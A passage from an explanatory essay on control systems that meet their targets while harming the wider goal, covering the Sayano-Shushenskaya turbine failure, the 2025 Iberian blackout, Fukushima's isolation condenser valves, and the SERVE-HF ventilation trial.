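At 4,400 MW, at least six units must be in the upper zone, because with only five there the total can reach only 4,260 MW. At 2,800 MW, at most four can be in the upper zone, because five would produce at least 2,850 MW. So each swing from one level to the other sends at least two units through the vibration zone, however the controller divides the load.

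Three of the nine units were actually holding steady. If those three stayed in zone III, at least three of the six regulating units had to be there at 4,400 MW and at most one could be there at 2,800 MW, so the minimum is again two crossings.

Unit 2 did not have to be one of the two units that crossed between zones. Had it run steadily at 600 MW, the other eight units could have followed the same swing with two crossings in total. Leaving Unit 2 in reserve would have required more crossings. With eight units running, six in the upper zone and two in the lower reach only 4,370 MW, so a total of 4,400 MW needs a seventh in the upper zone, and each full swing then requires at least three crossings. The dispatchers therefore had a real use for another turbine that night, even if Unit 2 was the wrong one to use.

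The grid's request therefore made crossings unavoidable, and Unit 2 made so many of them because it had been chosen and given priority. A smaller range would have avoided them. With six units in the upper zone, the station could have supplied anything from 3,420 to 4,635 MW without a crossing.

### Rival explanations

Rostekhnadzor attributed the failure to metal fatigue in the fastenings. Eighty steel studs, each 8 cm thick, held down the cover above the turbine. In the studs that investigators examined, fatigue cracks had spread across about 65% of the cross-section on average. Cracks of that size take time to grow, so much of the damage must have occurred before the night of 16 August. Six studs had undamaged threads, which suggests that they had no nuts on them when the cover came off. Fedorov and Petrenya think the nuts may have gradually come unscrewed.

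The courts took the same view of the cause. The Investigative Committee of Russia announced charges against seven managers and engineers for breaking safety rules, and a court convicted them in December 2014. The station's director and chief engineer were each sentenced to six years in prison. Power Magazine's *Russian Report Finds Hydroelectric Plant Catastrophe Resulted from Negligence, Laxity* lists faults in design, operation and repair among the contributing causes in the official report, so the regulator did not blame maintenance alone.

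The studs are the best physical evidence, but they don't rule out a role for the power target. Varying loads cause fatigue, and passing through zone II produces such loads. According to Science First Hand's *The Symphony of Catastrophes*, the official report named "multiple additional variable loads" on the unit as the main cause but did not establish their source. According to JEPIC's summary, however, regulating for the whole region exceeded the station's capability and caused pressure fluctuations, which broke the fastenings.

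Hamill doubts that fatigue in the studs is enough to explain the accident. He estimates that the water pushed the cover up with a force of about 2,000 tonnes, while the machinery resting on it weighed 1,500 tonnes and the flow through the wheel pushed down with another 7,500. A running turbine should then have stayed in place even without studs. He also points out that Units 7 and 9 suffered similar destruction, although nobody had reported cracked studs there.

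His alternative is a form of water hammer, a pressure surge that follows a sudden change of flow. If the generator abruptly lost its load and the governor, which controls the turbine's speed, shut the wicket gates in less than about six seconds, the water already in the draft tube would keep moving and leave a pocket of vapour behind it. When the pocket collapsed, the water would rush back and strike the cover from below.

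This would explain the violence of the failure and the damage to the other two units. However, Hamill called the idea speculative in 2010, and ten years later he had found no published figure for how fast the governor closed the gates. Geophysicists who studied the record from a nearby seismic station found no sign of a hydraulic impact. They found only small vibrations that began 2.7 seconds before the cover broke loose, which they attribute to the first nuts giving way. Interfax's *Watchdog says broken turbine blade, generator gyration not causes of Sayano-Shushenskaya HPP* (2009) reported that the head of Rostekhnadzor had rejected the impact theory within eight days of the accident. The plant's owner, RusHydro, also ruled out a shock in 2015, but it had an interest in the answer, so the seismic record should count for more.

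Water hammer would not rule out the power target as a contributing cause either. Hamill suspects that someone had shortened the gates' closing time to make the turbines respond faster to the grid. If so, the demand for quick regulation would have contributed through the governor's settings instead of through the crossings.

Kuznetsov and colleagues use control theory to propose a possible source of the vibration. Their model joins the generator, the turbine and the speed governor in one system of equations. In their model, the three together can sustain an oscillation with no outside force. Simpler models of the same unit did not show this effect.

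The conclusion therefore depends on how much detail the model includes. The model shows that such oscillations are possible in a unit of this kind, but it can't show that they occurred on 17 August or that they were strong enough to crack steel. If they did occur, the fault would lie in an unstable control loop, not in a badly chosen target.

Fatigue in neglected fastenings is by far the best-supported explanation for the failure, but the final trigger has not been settled. Erpenbeck regards fatigue as the root cause but thinks the cracked studs still had considerable strength, and lists water hammer and electrical faults as possible triggers.

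### How much the target contributed

Goal divergence in the strict sense requires every part to work as specified, and Unit 2's fastenings did not. As far as the logs show, the controller did what the grid dispatcher requested. Its target omitted wear, and it gave too little weight to avoiding zone II to keep a vibrating turbine out of it. The dispatcher and the station's operator also had different interests, since the dispatcher wanted steady frequency across Siberia and the station's operator needed the turbines to last, but the controller received only a power request in megawatts.

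Unit 2 regulated for nine hours and broke while it was in the rough zone. If each of its six passages through the zone lasted ten minutes, a figure assumed here for illustration, a failure unrelated to the zone would have had about one chance in nine of happening there. The timing is some evidence that the zone mattered, but coincidences of this size are common.

The longer record suggests that damage began before the day of the accident. Fedorov and Petrenya report 210 passages through not-recommended zones under group control, six of them that day. All 210 were probably Unit 2's, because it also made six crossings that night. If so, the last night accounted for about 3% of the crossings. The group controller could have contributed considerably more to the damage over several months than it did that night, although the turbine also vibrated heavily when it was not crossing zone II.

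The other regulating units provide an imperfect comparison. At least one of them must also have crossed the rough zone when the station moved between its extremes of output, but Unit 2 failed first, and only Unit 2 had vibration far over the limit. It would probably have survived the night if its turbine had not been cracked, or if it had been kept in reserve. If so, the accident required both the target and the neglect, and it makes little sense to divide the blame between them by percentage.

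An investigation of one accident can establish the order of events and the state of the metal, and show that the controller's instructions permitted the dangerous output. It can't show how often the same target would lead to the same result, because nobody can rerun the night with Unit 2 in reserve or Bratsk in service. Estimating that would require records from many stations, with and without automatic crossings. Kazantsev reports that units which follow frequently changing power requests wear out faster and need major repairs early. This supports the general mechanism, but it mainly concerns the servomotors that adjust the turbine, not the studs that hold down its cover.

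### Changes to the control rules

RusHydro had replaced all ten units by the end of 2014. The new turbines have a narrower rough zone and vibrate several times less. The station's protection system now includes vibration measurement with three redundant channels, which Fedorov and Petrenya describe as a first in world hydropower.

The rules for group controllers changed too. A Russian national standard, Rosstandart's *Единая энергетическая система и изолированно работающие энергосистемы* (2016), took effect in January 2017. It doesn't mention the accident, so any connection is inferred from its contents, but several clauses address what went wrong in 2009. A group controller must divide the station's total within the range permitted for each unit. It may not move a unit through a not-recommended zone just to follow the control centre's regulation requests. If a unit lacks the protective equipment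 to enforce all its operating limits, staff have to take it out of regulation and move it through the zone themselves. When vibration or another protected reading goes out of bounds, the unit automatically leaves group control.

Rosstandart also requires the group controller to stop following a power request once every unit under its control has reached its safe regulating limit, and to alert the staff and signal the control centre. These limits may not block commands from the grid's emergency automation or, where the group controller also regulates the power of individual units, those units' immediate automatic response to a change in frequency. For the old turbines, with six units in the upper zone, the controller would have stopped reducing output at 3,420 MW. The dispatcher would then have had to find the remaining 620 MW reduction elsewhere, with Bratsk out of reach, or wait while staff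 manually took a turbine through the zone below.

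## Accident investigations: voltage targets and protective limits, from Fukushima to the 2025 Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply in about half a minute. The Sayano-Shushenskaya accident involved one controller with one target, whereas the Iberian grid had hundreds of power plants, each with its own controller and protective trip. Many of these worked exactly as set while the grid's voltage ran out of control. Power was back in Portugal by 00:22 the next morning and in Spain by 04:00, according to pv Europe.

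ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), ENTSO-E's slide summary of the findings, describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first to result from overvoltage. Experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel. Its members, listed in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), also included staff of Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, and of the CNMC, the Spanish regulator. Both organisations had a stake in the findings. The panel declined to assign legal responsibility to anyone.

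Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) gives a minute-by-minute account. Its measurements are useful, but Red Eléctrica was itself under investigation, so its judgements about who was at fault deserve more caution.

### Reactive power and voltage

In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current swing back and forth 50 times a second. When they swing in step, all the energy flows one way, from the power station to the customer. The coils in motors and transformers make the current lag behind the voltage, so some of the energy flows into the coils' magnetic fields and out again without doing work. Engineers call this exchange reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). They call ordinary power active power and measure it in megawatts. Coils absorb reactive power, and capacitors supply it.

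Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage because the lines and transformers between a plant and the rest of the grid also behave mostly like coils. The voltage drop across a coil runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of the current through it. If the current is in step with the grid's voltage, the drop is a quarter of a cycle out of step and hardly changes the voltage's size. If the current lags by a quarter of a cycle, the drop falls exactly in step with the grid's voltage and subtracts from it in full. As an approximation,

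$$\Delta V \approx -\frac{X}{V}\,\Delta Q$$

where $\Delta Q$ is the change in the reactive power that the plant absorbs, $V$ the voltage, and $X$ the reactance of the connection, which measures how strongly it acts as a coil. A plant that absorbs less lets the voltage at its connection point rise.

Long transmission lines also supply reactive power when they carry little current, because they act partly as capacitors. They absorb more reactive power as the current grows, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows across the grid.

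### Fixed power factor

Most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, as Digital Substation reports. The power factor describes the proportion between active power $P$ and reactive power $Q$:

$$\text{power factor} = \frac{P}{\sqrt{P^2+Q^2}}$$

At a power factor of 0.98, $Q$ is always about 20.3% of $P$. A plant that produces 500 MW absorbs about 102 Mvar. If it drops to 300 MW, it absorbs about 61 Mvar. The power factor is still 0.98, so the controller has met its target, but the grid has lost 41 Mvar of absorption and its voltage rises.

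The next table compares this rule with two others for the same plant, in a made-up case where the grid's voltage rises from 415 to 417 kilovolts (kV) while the plant reduces its output.

| Control rule | Absorbed at 500 MW and 415 kV (Mvar) | Absorbed at 300 MW and 417 kV (Mvar) |
|---|---|---|
| Power factor of 0.98 | 102 | 61 |
| Constant 102 Mvar | 102 | 102 |
| 20 Mvar for each kV above 410 | 100 | 140 |

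Only the last rule uses the grid's voltage as its controlled variable. The constant rule at least does no harm when output changes, whereas fixed power factor makes matters worse when the grid needs more absorption.

The first installation to trip that day had been absorbing 165 Mvar. After it disconnected, the voltage at the nearest transmission substation rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV, partly because of the loss of power flow. If the same ratio held, a loss of 41 Mvar would raise the voltage there by roughly 1.5 kV. That is harmless from one plant but serious if ten plants in the same region reduce output together.

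Solar plants can change their output within seconds through their inverters, the electronics that connect the panels to the grid. Red Eléctrica describes abrupt schedule changes when market prices move. ENTSO-E found that some of these changes were fast enough to resemble the effect of connecting or disconnecting a piece of grid equipment.

The power factor rule was probably reasonable when Spain had few such plants, but it stayed the same as the mix of plants changed. According to Power Technology, thermal and hydroelectric plants were largely responsible for voltage control under a framework more than 25 years old. With enough of those running, a solar farm's changing absorption would hardly have mattered.

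### Half an hour of rising voltage

Soon after noon, the power flowing across the grid began to swing back and forth about once every 1.7 seconds. Red Eléctrica traced the swing to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz and thinks a fault in the plant's internal control probably caused it. At 12:19 there was a slower swing of a kind that recurs across the whole European grid.

Following a protocol shared with the French grid operator, staff switched in extra lines, cut exports, and set the direct-current link to France to send a constant amount of power. The swings died away, but the lower exports left lines lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Most of the plants that reduced their output to cut exports were solar plants in the south, because they had made the cheapest offers. They ran at a fixed power factor, so they also absorbed less reactive power as their output fell.

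Control room staff could absorb reactive power themselves using shunt reactors, large coils that they connect and disconnect by hand. They had disconnected several when the voltage dipped during the swings. By 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was back in service, and they did not have time to connect the rest. They had also asked for a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to help with the voltage, which could have been ready at 14:00.

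Each of these decisions is defensible. An undamped swing can split a grid, so damping it took priority, and doing so used up the margin for controlling voltage.

### The 75% rule

Large gas, coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants followed a different instruction, Operating Procedure 7.4. The grid operator gave them a reference for reactive power, and their output had to match it at least 75% of the time. ENTSO-E found that the requirements did not specify how fast or how smoothly a generator must respond when voltage changes. A generator that fell short of 75% also faced no economic consequence.

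On that day these generators did not provide effective support, and some fell short of the 75%. The panel adds that some may have had exemptions.

The share of time a generator matches its reference is a weak measure of how much it helps in an emergency. If the 75% requirement applied to a whole day, a generator could miss its reference for six hours and still comply. The cascade that caused the blackout took half a minute, or about 0.03% of a day. A generator could have matched its reference almost perfectly all year but contributed nothing during those seconds, with little effect on its compliance record.

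Red Eléctrica reads the same procedure differently. It says these plants had a duty to regulate voltage dynamically, and that the most important ones in the south and centre failed to do so. When it decided which plants had to run on 28 April, it assumed that these plants would fulfil that duty. Both readings can be correct, since the procedure could impose a general duty while the only compliance test measured something else. If so, Red Eléctrica was relying on a response that nobody had specified closely enough to check.

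### Trips that caused more trips

| Time | Lost generation (MW) | Location | Type of plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 | Granada | Wind, solar panels, solar thermal |
| 12:33:16 | 727 | Badajoz | Solar panels, solar thermal |
| 12:33:17 | 928 | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville, Cáceres | Solar panels, wind |

These figures are the panel's. Red Eléctrica had identified a loss of 834 MW in the third group but estimated from the drop in frequency that the true loss was nearer 1,150 MW, so its exact size remains uncertain.

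An overvoltage trip disconnects a plant to protect its equipment, but it also stops the plant from absorbing reactive power. Each trip therefore raised the voltage at neighbouring plants and made them more likely to trip too.

This starts more easily when the gap is small between the highest voltage that the grid may reach in operation and the voltage at which plants disconnect. The gap serves the same purpose as Skogestad's back-off from a hard limit. Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV, while Spain allowed up to 435 kV on occasion. Generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (2026), so the gap in Spain was 5 kV at most. The Granada trip alone raised the voltage by about 6 kV. If the Spanish grid had been running at its permitted maximum, one such loss would have pushed it to the next plant's trip voltage.

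Red Eléctrica argues that plant owners misread the rules. A ministerial order requires plants to withstand 440 kV for at least an hour and up to 480 kV briefly. These are minimum requirements, and the order does not require plants to disconnect at those voltages. Owners should add a time delay and a margin for measurement error, typically above 2%. With a 435 kV limit, a 2% margin would raise the trip setting to about 444 kV.

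That reading is fair, but an owner has little reason to follow it, because a low trip setting protects the owner's transformers and inverters, and a blackout mostly harms other people.

If Red Eléctrica is right, the earliest trips had a further cause. At Granada, the voltage on the transmission side was still within limits when the plant disconnected. A transformer whose ratio can change in steps connected the plants to the transmission grid. When voltages were low earlier in the half hour, it had probably moved to a step that kept the voltage up on the plants' side. For example, if that step gave 230 kV on the plants' side with the grid at 385 kV, and the grid then rose to 418 kV before the transformer changed step, the plants' side would have reached 250 kV, above the usual 245 kV maximum for that part of the network.

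The relay would then have reacted correctly to the voltage it measured, but the rules applied to the voltage at the grid connection. Red Eléctrica presents this as an inference. pv magazine reports that the panel could not find the cause of some disconnections because of gaps in the data.

The last line of defence was load shedding, which automatically cuts off customers when generation falls short. It acts on frequency, which was falling, so the system disconnected pumps first and then industrial and household demand. But disconnecting demand also raises voltage, and more plants tripped. The panel concludes that the defence plans worked as intended but could not stop a collapse of this kind.

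Meanwhile the direct-current link kept sending 1,000 MW to France. Staff had switched it to constant-power mode half an hour earlier to calm the swings, and it held that setpoint until seconds before the collapse, while Spain was losing thousands of megawatts and importing heavily over its other lines. Red Eléctrica doubts that anything could have saved the grid by then, but the link is still a clear case of a controller that met its target after the reason for it had gone.

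Under the official method for classifying grid incidents, Spain had no voltage violation before its total blackout. Voltage stayed above 110% of its nominal value for 16 seconds, but the method counts a violation only after 30, according to the section of the final report that the blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reprints.

### Poor instructions and broken ones

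| Equipment | Instruction | Did it comply? | Effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable plants | Hold a power factor | Mostly; Red Eléctrica reports misses in about 22% of cases | Absorption fell along with output |
| Conventional generators | Match a reactive reference 75% of the time | Some did not | Less absorption than the grid operator expected |
| Overvoltage protection | Stay connected up to a required voltage | Many settings departed from the requirements or from the grid's needs | Each trip raised the voltage |
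| Load shedding | Cut demand when frequency falls | Yes | Voltage rose further |
| Link to France | Export 1,000 MW | Yes, until the last seconds | Spain's shortage grew |

Fixed power factor, load shedding and the link to France are cases of goal divergence in the strict sense. A plant that disconnected below the required voltage is not, because it broke a rule that would have helped if followed. The conventional generators belong partly in each group, because those that missed the 75% requirement broke an instruction that was itself poor.

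Stricter enforcement would have kept some plants connected for longer, but it would not have made a solar farm at a fixed power factor respond to voltage. Even a farm that complied perfectly with the fixed power factor rule would have absorbed less reactive power whenever its output fell.

The final report names ineffective voltage control as the key phenomenon in the Iberian blackout. Some commentators blamed a lack of inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows any change in frequency. But in a passage quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, the panel finds that even much more inertia would not have prevented the Iberian grid from falling out of step with the rest of Europe.

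### The dispute over responsibility

The *Joint Statement* (2025) by SolarPower Europe and the Spanish and Portuguese industry associations UNEF and APREN says that renewable plants "were not legally allowed to participate in voltage control". UNEF adds that the plants were technically ready (Strategic Energy, 2025). A presentation by EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the power industry, instead stresses that Spain had for many years required the capability for voltage control, but nobody used it.

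These claims conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns how plants had to run and the other what their equipment had to be able to do. Red Eléctrica's own report confirms that a 2014 royal decree put renewable plants on power factor control. According to a statement by Red Eléctrica (2025), it asked for a new rule in 2020, and the CNMC approved one in June 2025, six weeks after the blackout. The grid operator had therefore wanted a different target for these plants for five years. The industry bodies are right that their members followed the rules, but "not legally allowed" does little to explain why an available remedy took so long. Some of those members' plants also disconnected too early.

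The Spanish government's inquiry found that there was too little voltage control capacity, that planning had failed and that some disconnections were premature. Giorgi (2025), in *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*, interprets these findings as implicating Red Eléctrica. Red Eléctrica replied that it had scheduled enough conventional plants and that these had not performed as required. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, spoke of "a perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews, 2026).

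The case against fixed power factor follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. It would hold even if every conventional generator had performed perfectly, although that might well have prevented the blackout.

### Changes to the voltage rules

The June 2025 rule lets renewable plants volunteer to follow voltage or reactive-power setpoints that the grid operator sends in real time. By mid-February 2026, 74 installations of all kinds had qualified, with a total capacity of about 6.7 gigawatts (GW), according to pv magazine. CNMC's *Resolución de 30 de junio de 2026* (2026) records that 22 GW out of a possible 63 GW had qualified by 22 June, and that 8 GW of that came from the group that includes renewables.

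The regulator's explanation for the rest is that many plants could already hold a setpoint but lacked the communications equipment to receive a new one every few minutes, which supports both sides of the earlier dispute. The 2026 resolution therefore adds a simpler mode, in which a plant holds a fixed setpoint for voltage or reactive power. The grid operator can change the setpoint by email with at least four hours' notice.

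The two options in this mode would behave differently in a repeat of April 2025. A plant with a fixed voltage setpoint would absorb more reactive power as soon as the voltage rose, even if nobody sent it a message, while one with a fixed reactive-power setpoint would keep absorbing the same amount, like the constant rule in the earlier table. The fixed reactive-power setpoint avoids the harm that a fixed power factor does, but it does not help counter the voltage rise.

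Money was the other obstacle. A solar plant can absorb reactive power at night, but its inverters then draw electricity from the grid, which the owner has to buy. Some plants had stopped controlling voltage in those hours and let the reactive power from their own cables flow into the grid. For plants on real-time setpoints, the regulator now pays, for each Mvar absorbed or supplied over an hour without production,

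$$0.05 \times 1.15 \times (\text{market price per MWh}) + 5 \text{ euros}$$

The payment is the market price of electricity multiplied by 0.05 and by 1.15, plus 5 euros. The 0.05 is the electricity the equipment uses per Mvar, the 1.15 covers the extra cost of buying that electricity, and the 5 euros cover wear and maintenance. At a market price of 60 euros, the payment is 8.45 euros. While the plant is generating, the payment is 2 euros, double the previous rate, and the penalty for failing to deliver is 1.2 times the payment. The old 75% rule had no such penalty.

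CNMC estimates that the scheme could cost consumers about 214 million euros a year if 70 GW took part. It expects savings to offset some of this, because fewer gas-fired plants would need to run solely to control voltage. There is no proof yet that the new rules steady the voltage. In January 2026 CNMC wrote that the effect would be measurable only once enough plants had joined.

The panel's 22 recommendations include moving away from fixed power factor and adopting a common European operating range of 380 to 420 kV, according to pv magazine. A limit of 420 kV would leave a 20 kV margin below a trip at 440 kV, enough to absorb the voltage rise from about three losses the size of Granada's.

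### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

An overvoltage trip protects one plant but harms the grid. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, on 11 March 2011, a protective system instead endangered the reactor it was meant to protect.

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser for cooling the reactor after a shutdown. Steam from the reactor passes through pipes in a tank of cool water, condenses, and drains back by gravity, so the system needs no pump. But the pipes carry reactor steam outside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. If one broke, radioactive steam would escape and the reactor would lose water, so valves on the pipes close when a circuit detects a break.

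A circuit without power can't detect anything. The designers made the loss of control power count as a pipe break, so that a dead detector would close the valves. That choice is safe against one danger and unsafe against another:

| When control power fails | Pipe intact | Pipe broken |
|---|---|---|
| Valves close | The reactor loses this cooling | The leak stops |
| Valves stay open | Cooling continues | Steam escapes outside the containment |

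The tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment and cut off both AC and battery power. Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the valves then closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on. The council considers the condenser a key issue in whether Unit 1 could have avoided a severe accident. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the arrangement "fail-dangerous" in these circumstances.

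Losing information was nearly as bad for the operators as losing cooling. When some battery power returned that evening, indicator lamps showed that two valves on system A, one of the condenser's two systems, were closed. The operators opened both at 6:18 p.m. and steam appeared, a sign that the condenser was working. Seven minutes later they closed one valve again. Modern Power Systems, citing the plant's owner, TEPCO, reports that the steam had stopped, which suggested that two further valves had shut on the isolation signal. The operators also feared that the tank was short of water.

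The valve logic was only one cause. Operators had shut off the other system, B, at 3:03 p.m., before the tsunami arrived, and the flood then cut the power they needed to restart it. An inspection that October found its tank still about 80% full. The valve logic did what its designers had specified, when the operators needed the opposite. But the case doesn't meet every condition for goal divergence, because the electrical supply had failed.

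Leaving the valves open by default would not have been clearly better, because a real pipe break would then have gone unchecked. A hazard analysis can compare the two dangers while the plant is being designed. Analysts then have to judge whether a loss of control power is more likely to coincide with a broken pipe or with an intact pipe and a hot reactor. After a flood that disables the whole electrical system, the pipe is almost certainly intact and the reactor hot.

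## Clinical trials: devices that reach their target and patients who do not benefit

A randomised clinical trial can show what would have happened without a device, a kind of question that the accident investigations could not answer. Researchers randomly assign patients to get either a device or only the usual treatment, then follow both groups for years. Random assignment tends to balance the groups in age, severity of illness and differences that nobody thought to measure. If clearly more people die in one group, the treatment is the likely reason.

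A trial also separates whether the device met its target, which its own records show, from whether the patients did better, which the hospital and death records of both groups show. An accident report has no second group to compare. But because trials compare whole treatments, a trial can show that a machine harmed people without showing which of its settings was responsible.

### How adaptive servo-ventilation works

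Many people with heart failure repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep. This happens either because the throat closes (obstructive sleep apnoea) or because the brain briefly stops sending the signal to breathe, even though the airway is open (central sleep apnoea).

Huljev Šipoš, Vergles and colleagues (2026), in *The Intersection of Cardiology and Sleep Medicine*, describe central apnoea as an unstable control loop. The body regulates breathing by sensing carbon dioxide in the blood. Heart failure can increase the time blood takes to travel from the lungs to the sensors from about 10 seconds to nearly 30, so the sensors respond late to changes in breathing. A few deep breaths lower carbon dioxide enough to stop the urge to breathe. Breathing pauses until carbon dioxide builds up again, then restarts too strongly. This cycle, called Cheyne-Stokes respiration, repeats every 45 to 90 seconds.

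Adaptive servo-ventilation (ASV) puts a second closed loop around the first. A bedside machine blows air through a mask at low pressure while the patient breathes out, and adds pressure, called pressure support, while the patient breathes in. With each breath, it measures the airflow and compares it with a target calculated from earlier measurements. According to *Sleep-Related Breathing Disorders*, the machine increases support when breathing is shallow, withdraws it when the patient breathes too much, and delivers breaths when the patient stops. *Adaptive Servo-Ventilation*, a study of patients around Lake Geneva, reports that some devices aim for 90% of the patient's spontaneous ventilation. This lets carbon dioxide rise slightly above the level at which breathing pauses.

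ResMed's *SERVE-HF study* lists the default settings for one such machine, which the company makes. The pressure is 5 cm of water while the patient breathes out, and the machine adds 3 to 10 cm of pressure support when the patient breathes in. Suppose a patient breathes 8 litres of air a minute on average, and the target is 90% of that, or 7.2 litres. When breathing falls to 5 litres a minute, the machine raises support towards 10 cm, which brings the total pressure on breathing in up to 15 cm. When breathing rises to 10 litres, support drops to 3 cm and the total to 8 cm, but no lower, even though the patient is already breathing more than the target.

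Clinicians judge the result by the apnoea-hypopnoea index, the number of pauses in breathing and shallow breaths per hour of sleep. Like the ventilation target, the index is a proxy for what clinicians and patients want, a longer and better life. It was a reasonable choice because heart failure patients with central apnoea tend to die sooner than those without it.

An earlier trial, CANPAP, had mixed results. It tested a simpler machine, which supplies one constant pressure (CPAP), in 258 patients with heart failure and central apnoea. *Sleep-Disordered Breathing* reports that the index fell by 21 events an hour and the heart pumped slightly better, but patients did not survive longer without a transplant. Researchers then looked separately at patients whose index had fallen below 15 and found that these patients' rate of death or transplant was 37% of the untreated group's. This raised hopes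 that a machine able to eliminate central apnoea would save lives.

But those patients were not chosen at random. People whose breathing responds well to a machine may have had healthier hearts from the start. The operators' logbooks in the output-and-wear example had a similar limitation.

### The SERVE-HF trial

SERVE-HF tested ASV in 1,325 patients at 91 centres. All had heart failure in which the left side of the heart pumped out 45% or less of its blood with each beat, and at least 15 apnoea events an hour, most of them central. The trial randomly assigned 666 patients to ASV plus usual medical treatment and 659 to medical treatment alone. The median follow-up was 31 months, according to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Treatment of Sleep-Disordered Breathing With Predominant Central Sleep Apnea by Adaptive Servo-Ventilation* (2015).

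The machine did its job. A summary by NEJM, the journal that published the trial, gives an average of 31.2 apnoea events an hour at the start and 6.6 after a year of treatment. The patients did worse, as the trial's main paper, *Adaptive Servo-Ventilation for Central Sleep Apnea in Systolic Heart Failure* (2015), reports:

| Outcome | With ASV | Without ASV | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
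|---|---|---|---|
| Death, lifesaving heart treatment or unplanned admission for heart failure | 54.1% | 50.8% | 1.13 (0.97–1.31) |
| Death from any cause | 34.8% | 29.3% | 1.28 (1.06–1.55) |
| Death from heart or circulatory disease | 29.9% | 24.0% | 1.34 (1.09–1.65) |

A hazard ratio divides the rate of an event in one group by the rate in the other. A ratio of 1.28 means that patients with the machine died at a rate 28% higher than patients without it. The difference of 5.5 percentage points is roughly one extra death for every 18 people treated. Symptoms and quality of life did not improve in patients with the machine, and the distance they could walk in six minutes shrank more than in the other group.

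The first row was the trial's primary endpoint, the outcome the researchers chose in advance as the main test, and it showed no significant difference. Results for other outcomes therefore deserve more caution, because a trial that checks many outcomes will sometimes find a difference by chance. The finding on deaths is still hard to dismiss, since deaths are easy to count and do not depend on anyone's opinion of the treatment, and the result went against what the researchers expected.

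According to the ACC's figures, 19% of the ASV group also took drugs for irregular heart rhythm, compared with 14% of the other group, so the ASV group may have included more people at risk. The imbalance seems too small to matter much. If those extra 5% had died at twice the usual rate, they would have added about 1.5 percentage points to the group's mortality, compared with the observed increase of 5.5 points.

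ResMed, which also helped fund the trial and had reason to prefer a different result, accepts that the risk is real and says that further analysis ruled out poor compliance and switching between groups as explanations. It had warned doctors in May 2015, before the full results came out. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Special safety notice* (2015) passed on the early estimate of a 10% yearly risk of cardiovascular death with the machine and 7.5% without. European guidelines later ruled out mask pressure for central apnoea in these patients.

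SERVE-HF meets the conditions for goal divergence more clearly than any of the accidents. Clinicians chose the treatment deliberately, apnoea events fell by almost four fifths, and the trial reports no malfunction that would explain the deaths. It also compared the device directly with existing practice, and more patients died in the group treated with the device.

### Four explanations for the deaths

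Researchers have proposed several reasons for the extra deaths. Each points to a different fault in the machine's instructions.

| Explanation | What would be wrong | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure in the chest weakens the heart | The pressure levels | Use lower pressures |
| The machine makes patients breathe too much | The minimum of 3 cm of support | Allow support to drop to zero |
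| Central apnoea helps a failing heart | The target itself | Leave central apnoea alone |
| The algorithm was outdated | The rule for adjusting pressure | Use a newer device |

*The Year in Cardiology 2015* (Komajda and Ruschitzka, 2016) discusses the first and third. Air pressure in the chest can reduce the amount of blood the heart pumps, especially in patients whose hearts fill at low pressure. *Patterns of adaptive servo-ventilation settings in a real-life multicenter study* (Jaffuel, Rabec and colleagues, 2020) describes this effect as clearly demonstrated.

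ResMed disputes that ASV caused the deaths. It cites a substudy in which ASV did not seem to weaken the left side of the heart, and an analysis in which the risk did not depend on how much pressure a patient received. The second argument is weaker than it sounds because staff adjusted the pressure to each patient's needs rather than assigning it at random. Under the default settings, every patient received at least 8 cm of pressure when breathing in, so the analysis cannot show whether a much lower pressure, such as 4 cm, would have been safer.

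Over-ventilation would harm patients in a different way. If the machine keeps adding 3 cm of support to someone who is already breathing enough, carbon dioxide falls too far. The blood becomes more alkaline and potassium drops, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. The machine's target would then be reasonable, and the fault would be a constraint that stops it from reducing support. Jaffuel and colleagues call this harm theoretical, because nobody had published simultaneous measurements of ventilation under ASV and its effects on the body. But in their own survey of 177 patients treated for at least a year, they found some at risk of over-ventilation with both device types they studied.

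The idea that central apnoea is useful would be the most serious problem for the choice of target, because if the pauses help the body compensate for a weak heart, a machine does more harm the better it abolishes them. Huljev Šipoš and colleagues point to growing evidence that the repeated drops in oxygen, and the stress response that follows, may instead make heart failure worse. They add that the depth and length of those drops may predict risk better than a count of events such as the index, which gives a ten-second pause the same weight as a forty-second one.

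### The search for dangerous heart rhythms

Most of the extra deaths were sudden, and ResMed thinks fatal heart rhythms very likely caused these. The risk was greatest in patients with the weakest hearts. If ASV disturbs the heart's rhythm, smaller disturbances should appear in recordings made during sleep.

*Effects of Adaptive Servo-Ventilation on Nocturnal Ventricular Arrhythmia in Heart Failure Patients* (Fisser, Gall and colleagues, 2022) reports a SERVE-HF substudy with usable overnight recordings from 239 patients at the start, 167 at three months and 141 at a year. Two people who did not know which treatment each patient had received counted the extra heartbeats and short runs of rapid beats that start in the heart's main pumping chambers.

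The median number of extra beats an hour fell from 29.1 to 26.0 over a year in the ASV group, and from 19.7 to 19.0 in the control group. Short runs of rapid beats occurred in 24% of the ASV group and 18% of the control group, both at the start and after a year. Fisser and colleagues found no significant effect of the machine on either measure and concluded that their results do not support the rhythm explanation.

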